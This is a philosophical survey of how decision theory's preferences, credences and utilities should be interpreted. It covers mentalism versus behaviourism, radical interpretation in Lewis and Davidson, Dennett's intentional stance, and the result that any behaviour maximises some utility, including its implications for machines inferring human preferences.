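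Evidence that people violate expected utility theory does not refute the first premise, since most rival theories also contain preferences. Moscati finds a harder case in the theories of Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer, which explain choices by simple rules called heuristics. A shopper who always buys the brand she recognises need not have ranked the brands. If both kinds of theory are respectable, the argument seems to imply that preferences are real according to one and heuristics are real according to the other, and it doesn't help us choose between them. Moscati also complains that the word "real" becomes uninteresting if every construct is simply declared real.

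The first complaint is right, but it limits the argument more than it refutes it. Dietrich and List mention Simon's and Gigerenzer's approaches as serious competitors and leave it to research to decide between them. Their conclusion depends on the success of theories that include preferences, just as belief in electrons depends on the success of physics, although physicists have no respectable rival theory without electrons.

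Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show that the dispute matters in practice. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices, since he takes medium over small in one case and small over medium in the other. He is politely avoiding the largest apple on offer, but his choices would fit equally well if he cared about what others think of him, or had complicated preferences that depend on which apples are left in the bowl.

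A behaviourist could look for more choices, for example by leaving the guest alone with the apples. If he then takes the largest, he probably cares about the company. Dietrich and List also want to allow other evidence, such as his own account of his reasons. The two readings fully conflict only if two explanations imply the same choices in every possible situation. A behaviourist then has to deny that there is anything left to explain, although the guest may be able to tell us that he was embarrassed. That is a good reason to prefer mentalism if we want to know why he took the small apple.

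Mentalism does not require economists to study brains. Some radical neuroeconomists hope to explain choices by brain processes instead of preferences, since the state of the brain determines the state of the mind. Dietrich and List reply that the best explanation of something need not describe what it is made of. If a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, its desire to eat and its belief that there is food there explain why. If it then smells food in the living room, we can predict that it will go there instead. Nobody could make that prediction by tracing each nerve signal from the cat's nose to its legs. Dietrich and List therefore agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics should not become a branch of neuroscience. They think this argument supports a "brainless" economics, and that Gul and Pesendorfer mistakenly took it to support a mindless one. Brain scans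 may still help to decide between rival theories of choice.

### Why did she drink tea?

Many philosophers favour mentalism because they want decision theory to refine folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining acts by beliefs and desires. Thoma shares this aim but argues that it gives no reason to read preferences as mental states.

In her example, she drinks coffee at breakfast one day and tea the next, though both are available each day. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to keep calm for an important meeting on the second day. This is a good explanation, and it mentions only a few simple desires.

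A decision-theoretic model of her choices needs more detail. If the outcomes are just "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", she strictly prefers coffee on one day and tea on the other, which the theory forbids for an agent with stable preferences. The modeller has to include the meeting and the caffeine in the outcomes. To cover other mornings, he also has to include whether she is late, whether she would use the last tea bag, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is present. The preferences in the model are therefore between detailed descriptions of a morning. Thoma calls attitudes to such outcomes fine-grained, and attitudes to simple things like the taste of coffee coarse-grained.

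She argues that fine-grained preferences explain very little, even if they are mental. Suppose a child swaps one mythical-creature card for another and, when asked why, answers, "because I preferred it". We would think she was mocking us, since we wanted to know what she liked about the card. Replacing "it" with a complete description of the card would not help, because we still wouldn't know which features attracted her and which she put up with. We can often work this out from a pattern of swaps, but then the explanation comes from the pattern, which a behaviourist can use too.

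A mentalist might think it safer to infer the child's desires from her preferences than from her choices. Thoma answers that the two differ only when someone chooses against her preferences, and then the preference doesn't explain the choice. In all other cases, the choice is an equally good guide to her desires.

She adds that mentalism excludes ordinary decisions. In her example, she thinks only of delicious coffee one sleepy morning and makes some. She acts intentionally and for a reason, and the coffee may well serve her desires best overall. But she has formed no attitude to the outcome of drinking coffee on a day when she has no meeting, is not late and has plenty of milk. If preferences are attitudes to such outcomes, the theory does not apply to her, even if her choices over the years are perfectly consistent.

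A mentalist can reply that consistency needs explaining. If a meeting would have stopped her from making coffee, something in her must be weighing calm against taste, perhaps unconsciously. Thoma accepts that we could call this weighing, but argues that it could produce the choice directly, without first producing a fine-grained preference, and explain just as much.

This argument is strong for breakfast, where nothing important is uncertain, but less convincing for the picnic. If the planner moves indoors after hearing a bad forecast, we explain this by saying that she became less confident of dry weather, and the model contains that credence. Its object, dry weather, is as coarse-grained as the taste of coffee. Thoma allows that deriving preferences from separate beliefs and desires could explain more where people plausibly have those attitudes, though she doubts that this is worth the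 loss of generality. She also has no objection to graded beliefs about simple things. The picnic suggests a mixed reading, on which some of the credences are states of mind even if the preferences between complete outcomes only summarise choices.

### Evaluations, dispositions and markets

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, has a more demanding idea of preference. Moscati reports that Hausman takes preferences to be total comparative evaluations, which are more like judgements than desires. In this sense, the planner prefers outdoors to indoors if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks is relevant, including any promise she made to her guests. If her preference left out the promise, her preference and beliefs together could not determine what she does.

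Erik Angner objects that economists show little sign of treating preferences as the products of such exhaustive reflection. He thinks that in practice they treat them more like simple desires that need no further basis. Thoma objects that Hausman's reading confines the theory to unusually thorough deliberators. Part of the answer is that a "total" judgement need not be careful, since even a snap judgement can be total if nothing else influences the choice. Hausman also called a complete ranking a "remarkable intellectual achievement", so he probably didn't expect ordinary shoppers to have one. But if no shopper has one, his account describes preferences in an ideal chooser and leaves open how much of the model is true of real people.

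Guala proposes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs. Saying that Tony prefers Vesuvio means that he would go there if he believed both restaurants were open. This differs from behaviourism because Tony still has the disposition on a night when he eats elsewhere. It also differs from mentalism because many different mechanisms could give something the disposition. Guala compares preference to force in physics, a general concept that covers gravity and electromagnetism, each of which has its own theory.

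Committees show why he wants such a broad concept. Suppose three friends vote on where to hold a picnic. Ann ranks the lake first, then the park, then the beach. Ben ranks the park first, then the beach, then the lake. Cara ranks the beach first, then the lake, then the park. The group chooses the lake over the park, the park over the beach, and the beach over the lake, each by two votes to one. A single person could make the same circular choices if she picked the prettier of two places unless the other was much closer. Both choosers have intransitive preferences, but psychology explains only the single person's, because the group's come from the voting rule.

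Dietrich and List could reply that a disposition that motivates action is what they mean by a mental state. Guala admits that the dispute is partly about words, but thinks their definition misses what economists are arguing about, which is how much psychology they need to study. His own account also relies on beliefs. If a committee's preferences depend on its beliefs, calling those preferences dispositions doesn't explain what it is for a committee to believe something.

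Don Ross defends Gul and Pesendorfer by arguing, according to Moscati, that economics is about markets and that the choices that matter are a population's total demand and supply. On this view, the economic agent need not be a person, and asking what it has in mind would be a mistake. If a sugar tax reduces cake sales by a tenth, an economist can record this without knowing who gave up cakes for their health and who did so to save money.

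This is a good defence of behaviourism for market data. Moscati replies that it does not help us understand the many models of individual choice that economists have produced over the past forty years. A population also may not choose consistently even if each of its members does, as with the three friends, who each have an orderly ranking but have none as a group. A market is not a vote, but we still have to find out in each case whether it behaves like a single maximiser.

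### What could justify the advice?

Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how people choose, but that we cannot do without the behaviouristic reading when the aim is normative. There is a good reason for the second claim, which concerns how advice about choices could be justified. The claim sounds backwards because people usually ask for advice about how to act on the beliefs and desires they already have.

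Suppose the planner's original utilities measure how strongly she desires each outcome, and she stays indoors because she hates the risk of a ruined afternoon. On the mentalist reading, expected utility theory implies that she has made a mistake, because the outdoor picnic scores 7 and the indoor one 6. She can reasonably ask why the average of her desires should decide what she does on a single afternoon. Savage's theorem does not justify using that average, because the utility function in the theorem need not measure the strength of anyone's desires.

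The behaviourist reading avoids the question. Suppose she is indifferent between the indoor picnic and a lottery with an 80% chance of the dry picnic and a 20% chance of the wet one. The indoor picnic then has a utility of 8 by definition, and she maximises expected utility by staying in. The only advice left is to keep her preferences consistent. One argument for doing so is that someone who prefers cake to fruit, fruit to biscuits and biscuits to cake might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the food she started with, three pennies poorer.

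If preferences only summarise choices, decision theory can give very little advice. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* sets out the objection that such a theory cannot restrict choice in new situations. If a friend offers the planner her first boat trip, both accepting and refusing may be consistent with everything she has chosen before. A behaviourist can tell her to do what she would choose, but that is what she is trying to find out. To get any guidance, she has to consider how much she would enjoy the trip and how likely the water is to be rough. These are desires and credences that she has before she chooses, so the question of why she should average them arises again.

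## What would make it true that something has beliefs and desires?

Anyone who advises the planner to act on her credences and desires assumes that she has them. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have them, and their answers have different implications for a person or program that maximises expected utility.

### Symbols in the head and dispositions to respond

In *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor defended representational realism, the view that beliefs are symbols in the brain. On this view, the planner believes that the day will be dry if her brain contains a sentence-like representation with that meaning, and the representation guides what she does to get what she wants. Fodor's best argument is that anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. For example, anyone who can think that Ann admires Ben can also think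 that Ben admires Ann, which is easy to explain if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order.

Daniel Dennett objected with the example of a chess program whose designer remarked that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helped people predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program represented such a rule, and the early queen moves were a side effect of other instructions. Fodor can reply that the program has no such belief, and that his theory covers only thoughts that occur as steps in reasoning. He then needs a separate account of beliefs that people have never thought about. The planner presumably believed last week that sandwiches are lighter than pianos, but her brain probably didn't contain a sentence about it.

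Fodor holds that a system needs meaningful symbols to have beliefs and desires, so maximising expected utility is not enough. The calculating program might qualify because it stores symbols for what each picnic is worth, but those symbols would also need the right connection to picnics to have meaning. The threshold program has no such symbols, so on Fodor's view it cannot have a desire about a picnic.

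According to the dispositionalism that Eric Schwitzgebel set out in 2002, to believe that the day will be dry is to fit a certain stereotype well enough, however the brain stores information. A typical believer would say that it will be dry, leave her umbrella at home, infer that the grass will be dry enough to sit on, and feel surprised if it rained. The best argument for this view comes from mixed cases. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but her spontaneous reactions to people show a consistent bias. She fits part of the stereotype for believing that the races are equally intelligent, and Schwitzgebel thinks there need not be a hidden fact about whether she *really* believes it.

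The main objection is that beliefs seem to cause these dispositions. If believing it will stay dry partly consists in being disposed to leave the umbrella at home, the belief does not seem to explain why the planner left it there. A dispositionalist can answer that the belief explains the act by connecting it to a wider pattern, as fragility explains why a glass broke.

On this view, an expected-utility maximiser has the part of the stereotype that concerns choice. The other parts can matter too, since the planner and her state-dependent double make the same choices but rain surprises them differently. A program that maximised expected utility without feeling or inferring anything would be, at best, a mixed case of having beliefs and desires.

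### Lewis's radical interpreter

Interpretationism is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them, given certain constraints on interpretation. Its best-known versions, by the philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson, both rely on decision theory.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his physical history, and how he would have behaved in other circumstances. We have to work out from these facts what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

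Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to ask how the physical facts *determine* the mental ones, not to propose a practical method. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe. If the interpreter can succeed in principle, we can explain beliefs without adding anything to the physical world.

The interpreter needs principles that connect movements with attitudes, and Lewis took these from common sense. He proposed six, four of which mainly concern language. The other two constrain beliefs and desires directly:

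- **Charity.** We should interpret Karl as believing and desiring roughly what we would have believed and desired with his evidence and training.
- **Rationalization.** The beliefs and desires we assign should give Karl good reasons for his behaviour. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of expected utility: of the ways Karl could behave at a given time, the one he carries out should have the highest expected utility by the credences and utilities we assign him.

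Suppose we watch the planner carry her basket into the garden. Rationalization allows us to assign her either a credence of 0.7 in dry weather and a preference for dry picnics, or a credence of 0.9 in rain and a preference for wet ones. Charity rules out the second interpretation if she has just seen a clear sky and has had an ordinary upbringing.

Lewis called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". On his view, then, part of having beliefs and desires is acting roughly so as to maximize expected utility. This would answer the objection that a representation theorem shows only how we *could* describe someone, because having the beliefs would largely consist in fitting that description.

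### The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem

Lewis referred to Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker had proved a representation theorem. Savage kept acts, states and consequences separate, whereas Jeffrey assigned both credence and desirability to propositions. We can think of the planner as ranking pieces of news, such as "it will be dry" or "I will have the picnic outdoors". An act is then a proposition that she can make true.

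The desirability of a proposition is a weighted average over the ways it could come true. If $X$ and $Y$ cannot both be true, then

$$V(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,V(X) + P(Y)\,V(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

"I will have the picnic outdoors" could come true on a dry day, with a value of 10, or on a wet day, with a value of 0. If choosing to have it outdoors is no evidence about the weather, the average is still 7.

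The axioms require the planner's ranking to be complete and transitive. If $X$ ranks above $Y$ and the two can't both be true, "$X$ or $Y$" must rank between them. Other axioms ensure that comparisons of probability are consistent and that the ranking has no jumps. Every proposition must also divide into more specific ones without end. Bolker proved that if a ranking meets these conditions, some probability function and some desirability function fit it.

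Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, think the strongest case for interpretationism rests on this theorem. The interpreter observes what someone does, infers her preferences, and then uses the theorem to deduce her beliefs and desires. If having those attitudes is nothing more than being representable in this way, that deduction cannot go wrong.

### Davidson's two stages

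Davidson pointed out that a preference for tea over coffee already has content, so an interpreter who starts with preferences assumes part of what needs explaining. Asking people to choose between gambles does not help, because they must understand each gamble's description, and the interpreter does not yet know their language.

What we take a speaker to mean also depends on what we take her to believe. If she assents to a sentence whenever she sees rain, we can take it to mean that it is raining only if we assume she believes what she sees. Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter must therefore work out beliefs and meanings together. He took decision theory as his model because it derives credences and utilities together from choices.

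He later developed this into a two-stage method, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson illustrate with a speaker called Karla. In the first stage, the interpreter presents her with pairs of sentences in her own language, without knowing what any of them mean, and observes which one she would rather have true. He first looks for the expression that means "not both", because every other truth-functional connective can be defined from it. Karla's preferences give him clues to logical structure. In Jeffrey's theory, for example, if she ranks a sentence above an empty truth such as "it will rain or it won't", she must rank the sentence's denial below that truth. Once the interpreter knows the structure, he can apply a version of the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem to find out how confident she is of each sentence, and so which sentences she holds true.

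In the second stage, he assigns meanings to her sentences so that as many as possible of those she holds true are in fact true, which is Davidson's version of the principle of charity.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that the first stage can begin, since Karla might pick a sentence either because she wants it to be true or because she believes it is. They also cite Wlodek Rabinowicz, who pointed out that Bolker's theorem needs more propositions than any language has sentences. Their central argument, which also applies to Lewis, is that every existing theorem leaves beliefs underdetermined, makes demands that real agents do not meet, or needs information that the physical facts do not supply.

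### Snow in London and snow in Copenhagen

One problem for the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem is that an agent's preferences can underdetermine her beliefs. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of Karla, who would like two propositions to be true: that it will snow in London in December 2020 and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen that month and she will have a successful career. Presumably she either believes one more strongly than the other or is equally confident of both, but her preferences may not determine which of these is true.

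They do not give numbers, but the following table shows how this can happen. Each half of the table describes a possible Karla.

| Outcome | Credence (A) | Desirability (A) | Credence (B) | Desirability (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career, snow in both cities | 0.05 | 10 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Career, snow only in London | 0.15 | 10 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Career, snow only in Copenhagen | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
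| Career, snow in neither | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| No successful career | 0.50 | −5 | 0.25 | −10 |

Under description A, her credence in London snow with a career is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, and her credence in Copenhagen snow with a career is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. Under description B, these credences are 0.40 and 0.35, respectively. So she is more confident of the Copenhagen proposition under A and of the London proposition under B.

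The two descriptions nevertheless give the same ranking of every proposition. In each row, credence times desirability is the same under both, and B comes from A by a general rule:

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\big(1 + cV(X)\big), \qquad V'(X) = \frac{V(X)}{1 + cV(X)}$$

Here $c$ is 0.1. The new credences add up to 1, and if one proposition has a higher $V$ than another, it also has a higher $V'$. Karla A gives herself an even chance of a successful career, while Karla B is more confident but would mind failure twice as much. No one could tell them apart by their preferences between propositions.

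Hattiangadi and Stefánsson claim that such reversals are possible for any two logically independent propositions, as long as the product of credence and desirability is not close to zero for either. This is too strong. The rule multiplies each credence by $1 + cV(X)$, so two equally desirable propositions have the same multiplier and their credences stay in the same order. If Karla did not care where it snowed, the interpreter could combine each proposition with the same piece of bad news, and the one she thought more likely would raise the average more. The example therefore works only if Karla prefers snow in one city to snow in the other, as she does in the table.

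The value of $c$ is also limited, because no credence may become negative. If Karla's desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, the only permissible value of $c$ would be zero and her credences would be unique. But it is doubtful that anyone has such desires, and even more doubtful that a person needs them to have beliefs. The underdetermination therefore remains for ordinary people, though it affects fewer pairs of propositions than Hattiangadi and Stefánsson suggest.

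For Davidson, the problem affects meaning as well as belief. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, one probability function gives Karla a credence of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.4 in another, while a second function reverses the figures. If she holds true whatever she believes to a degree above 0.5, which sentence she holds true depends on the function. An interpreter who tries to make the sentences she holds true come out true would then translate her differently under each function.

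### Stronger theorems and richer inputs

The obvious remedy is to impose stronger conditions on preferences, as Savage did, but too few people meet them. His theorem requires, for every consequence, an act that produces it in every possible state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two such acts are enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even two are too many. Suppose Karla thinks a meteorite might kill everyone soon. She would need to have a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No such act is possible, and a sensible person need not have any attitude to it.

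If an interpretationist uses the theorem to define belief, people without the required preferences would have no beliefs. A constructivist who defines credence that way faces the same problem. It would not matter to someone who wanted only a model of ideal choice.

Other theorists have obtained unique credences by adding to Jeffrey's framework. In 1999, James Joyce added a relation of comparative confidence, so the model takes as given whether Karla is more confident of one proposition than another. This solves the mathematical problem, but it gives the interpreter one of the facts he was supposed to discover.

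In 1998, Richard Bradley added preferences between conditional statements. Someone might prefer learning that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine to learning that if there is beef there will be beer. We can see whether Karla chooses chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice would reveal her preference between the two conditionals. Davidson's interpreter could show her the sentences, but he would first have to recognise her word for "if". With his method, he can identify only connectives that form sentences whose truth depends solely on the truth or falsity of their parts, and the conditional Bradley needs is not one of these.

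Theories of how people actually choose have the same problem. Prospect theory, the best-known alternative to expected utility, derives "decision weights" from choices but does not specify the credences behind them.

### What Lewis and Davidson can reply

Lewis answered in advance that if someone proved that two different interpretations fit all the known constraints perfectly, this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider it foolhardy to hope for a better theorem, because its conditions would have to be weak enough for every believer to meet, yet strong enough to single out one set of beliefs.

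In *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023), Elliott replies that Lewis never needed such a theorem. Lewis was a functionalist who identified beliefs and desires with inner states that typically play certain roles in creatures of a given kind. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he admitted that he had stated the original problem in "an unduly individualistic way". The roles of beliefs and desires include responding to evidence as well as producing behaviour, and they require only the imperfect rationality of ordinary people. Nothing in ordinary thinking about minds implies that preferences alone determine beliefs.

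Elliott distinguishes what a decision *theory* requires of preferences from what a *theorem* requires to prove that they have a unique representation. This is a good answer to the complaint that Savage's conditions are too demanding. A person's preferences can agree perfectly with expected utility even if she has no attitude to impossible acts, but they will then have more than one representation.

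Elliott also denies that we can infer preferences from hypothetical choices. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist approaching in the same lane. He most prefers to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and then to stop. To test how he ranks the last two, we imagine that he cannot change lanes. But Karl would have to learn that he can't, and he might infer that the other cyclist can't either, and so stop. His choice would then reveal a preference he formed after receiving new evidence, not the one he has now.

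Lewis's interpreter therefore considers how Karl would behave after any course of experience. Someone who never meets a clown may still be afraid of clowns, because he would run if he met one. This gives the interpreter much more evidence than choices alone, but it does not by itself solve the snow problem, because if Karla updates by Bayes' rule, descriptions A and B predict the same choices after anything she might learn.

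Something else has to separate the two descriptions, and Lewis accepted that causal roles leave the content of beliefs badly underdetermined. According to Elliott, he added principles of "humanity", which favour attitudes that we would find reasonable or at least intelligible, and so count against an interpretation on which someone wants a saucer of mud for its own sake. Such principles could favour one description of Karla. Given a successful career, description A puts the chance of snow at 0.4 in London and 0.5 in Copenhagen, while description B puts it at about 0.53 and 0.47. If she has studied records in which Copenhagen is the snowier city, and has no reason to connect the weather with her career, her beliefs are more reasonable under A.

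Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter could use the records in this way only if he already knew what Karla took them to show and what she believed beforehand. Elliott replies that the interpreter can work out all of these at once, as we solve simultaneous equations. A state counts as an experience of something round if it is both usually caused by round things and usually leads to suitable beliefs and behaviour. This removes the circularity, because neither the experience nor the belief has to be identified before the other. But Lewis only sketched the principles of humanity, and nobody has shown that they would leave a single interpretation.

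The alternative is to accept that some facts about belief are indeterminate. Lewis accepted this where no interpretation fits perfectly and several make equally good compromises, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Davidson went further and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales. The comparison doesn't fit the snow example, because moving from A to B changes which proposition Karla thinks more likely, while changing the temperature scale never changes which of two days is hotter. Davidson could say that there is no fact about which proposition she thinks more likely, but that is hard to accept if she would answer without hesitation when asked.

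Interpretationists therefore do not treat every expected-utility maximiser as a believer. Davidson thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs, which excludes a program that just prints "outdoors" or "indoors". Lewis would count the calculating program's stored numbers as beliefs and desires only if they played roughly the roles that beliefs and desires play in us. The numbers help produce the program's output, but it never revises them in light of experience, so the resemblance is slight. Most people would count as believers, although they do not maximise expected utility exactly.

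### Patterns, mistakes and fictions

Dennett set a weaker condition for having beliefs. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in many circumstances.

Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything we do from physics. Suppose they watch a woman take a call from her husband, who says he is bringing his boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. A human listener could predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians could predict this too, but only after an immense calculation, and they would be amazed that the listener had managed without one. Dennett concluded that they would be missing a pattern that is really there.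 In *Real Patterns* (1991), he held that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item, even if the description contains some errors. Two observers might use different patterns and make different errors, and there need not be a deeper fact about which of them has identified the true beliefs.

One objection is that predictive success may not last. Commenting on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a forum post that defends Dennett's idea, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why an AI system that has behaved like a rational agent so far should continue to do so in new situations. In reply, jbkjr said that we can require the predictions to hold in new situations, but agreed that explaining why they do takes further assumptions about how the system works. The threshold program's output after the new heating arrived is a simple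 example of predictions failing in a new situation.

By Dennett's standard, an expected-utility maximiser is a believer if treating it as one gives an observer a real advantage. The calculating program is simple enough that a description of its code is just as useful, and the threshold program has an even shorter description, "it prints 'outdoors' above 0.6". The advantage grows as the system becomes more complicated and its behaviour more varied. Researchers have since tried to turn this comparison into a mathematical test.

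Paul Churchland thought that beliefs probably don't exist. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and a poor one. It explains little about sleep, learning, memory or mental illness, it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and it fits badly with what we know about the brain. He expected science to abandon beliefs as chemists abandoned phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things.

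The success of everyday predictions is a good objection to Churchland's claim that there are no beliefs. When a friend says she will meet us at noon, we can usually rely on finding her there, and we could not learn as much from a brain scan. This objection is better than the common charge that Churchland refutes himself by believing his own claim, which assumes that asserting something requires believing it. He would deny that. If he is right, no expected-utility maximiser, whether person or program, believes anything. Behaviourists could still use the mathematics to summarise choices, but the states that mentalists take it to describe would not exist.

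Adam Toon's *Mind as Metaphor* (2023) tries to keep ordinary talk of beliefs without treating beliefs as inner states. According to his fictionalism, we speak as if people had something like written notes inside their heads, and we use this fiction to describe complicated patterns in what they do. The view's main attraction is that it explains why belief talk is useful even if neuroscientists never find anything in the brain that corresponds to a belief. But pretending seems to require beliefs and intentions, so a fictionalist has to explain pretence in some other way, perhaps as a practice of speaking and responding that people can learn without representing its rules.

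A fictionalist holds that neither the planner nor the calculating program literally has beliefs, but that both have them within the fiction if their behaviour makes the description apt. We learn much more from the fiction about the planner, because it connects her choice of a picnic with what she says, what surprises her and what she does when the forecast changes.

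## If any behaviour maximises some utility, is a planet an agent?

Lewis and Dennett both assign beliefs and desires partly by asking which ones would make a system's behaviour rational. This part of their method rules nothing out if every behaviour is rational given some set of desires. The sceptic on LessWrong said that anyone can interpret Saturn as an agent if they like, and a short proof supports him.

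### A utility function for every policy

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, would have liked to show that all utility maximisers of a certain kind share some characteristic behaviour. He concluded that they do not, because we can describe any agent at all as one of them. Take any policy $\pi$. Call a complete history of observations and acts $h$, its $n$th act $a_n$, and everything that comes before that act $h_n$. Then define

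$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_n = \pi(h_n) \text{ for every } n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A system that follows $\pi$ always performs the act that $\pi$ gives, so its utility is always 1. Its expected utility is therefore 1 whatever the probabilities are. No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy can do better.

For the threshold program, this function gives 1 to every history in which the program prints "outdoors" exactly when the chance of dry weather is above 0.6. It contains nothing about the value of a picnic. Nobody could write the function down without already knowing what the program prints, so it cannot help anyone predict the program. A machine could work out what the threshold program would print, assign that word a utility of 1, and then print the word with the highest utility, but it could just as well skip the utilities and print the word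 it had already worked out. Hilary Putnam similarly claimed that, under a suitable mapping, any ordinary object carries out any program.

### Saturn, a lectern and a thermostat

To apply the proof to Saturn, we can treat the pull of the Sun and other bodies as the planet's observations and its acceleration at each moment as its act. The laws of motion and gravity are then its policy. The utility function gives 1 to every history in which Saturn accelerates as those laws require, so Saturn maximises it.

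We could instead attribute a more ordinary desire to Saturn, such as staying on its present orbit. This fits everything astronomers have seen, but it falsely predicts that Saturn would steer back if a passing star pushed it off course. The planet would follow a new orbit instead.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, used the lectern in his lecture room as an example. We might say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. Dennett objects that we already knew it would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to fit. If a porter carried the lectern into the corridor, it would stay there too, and we would have to decide that it now believes the corridor is the centre of civilisation.

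A thermostat is a better candidate for an agent than a planet because it turns on the heater when someone opens a window on a cold day, as we would expect if it wanted the room to be warm. *Agents*, from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes preferences as "embedded in the thermostat", although the thermostat arguably does not know that it has them. The textbook defines agents broadly enough to include the wind and gravity, but reserves preferences for "purposive" agents. It treats whether something is purposive as a modelling assumption that may suit one application and not another.

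The thermostat's apparent goal depends on what it is connected to, though. If an electrician replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Dennett points out that the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it concerns heat. He imagines giving it eyes to spot people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, and makes it more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat.

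One could say that the thermostat serves its designer's preference. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the problem the designer wants to solve, and the agent need not represent it. This account works for a thermostat, but not for people, because nobody designed them.

### Does she like picnics or hate them?

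In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied a harder version of the problem, which is whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people often make mistakes. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives a number to each act in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. A planner can be rational, biased or perverse. The machine observes only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

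Suppose the picnic planner goes outdoors when the chance of dry weather is 0.9, but stays indoors when it is 0.7 or 0.2. With the original values, the outdoor picnic is worth 9, 7 and 2 on average on these days, and the indoor picnic is always worth 6. We would probably say she is too afraid of rain on the 0.7 day. The table gives this explanation and four others, and lists the rewards for the three days in the same order.

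| Explanation | Reward outdoors | Reward indoors | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 9, 7, 2 | 6, 6, 6 | Takes 2 off outdoors, then picks the higher |
| Cautious, reversed | −9, −7, −2 | −6, −6, −6 | Changes every sign, then does the same |
| Rational | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | Picks the higher |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, −1 | Picks the lower |
| Rule-following | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Outdoors at 0.9, otherwise indoors |

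All five explanations give the same choices. The rational one applies Dewey's construction to one act at a time, since it rewards her for whatever she does.

The differences matter to anyone who wants to help her. If the cautious explanation is correct, her own choices give her a total of 21 over the three days. A helper who knew this would also send her outdoors on the 0.7 day, for a total of 22. A helper who believed the reversed explanation would keep her indoors on the two better days and send her out in the worst weather, for the lowest possible total of 14.

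Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we can choose the planner freely. More observation would not help, because their proof assumes that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation. Savage's theorem avoids this result only because it assumes that the planner's preferences come from maximising expected utility, so the question of whether she is making a mistake does not arise.

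### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

When theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits has to determine what the person does, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. The last three explanations in the table consist of such a description and a few extra instructions, so they are always close to the minimum length.

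The cautious explanation needs more information. Her choices do not show that she takes exactly 2 off the outdoor picnic, because any amount between 1 and 3 would lead to the same choices. For a real person, a full explanation would have to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, so the explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each person and each product.

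They prove that the three odd explanations are among the simplest, but they only conjecture that the intended one is not. Their evidence is that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring someone's preferences from her behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, since describing a person's biases adds many details beyond those needed to predict her choices. The conjecture also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the intended explanation has the code "0".

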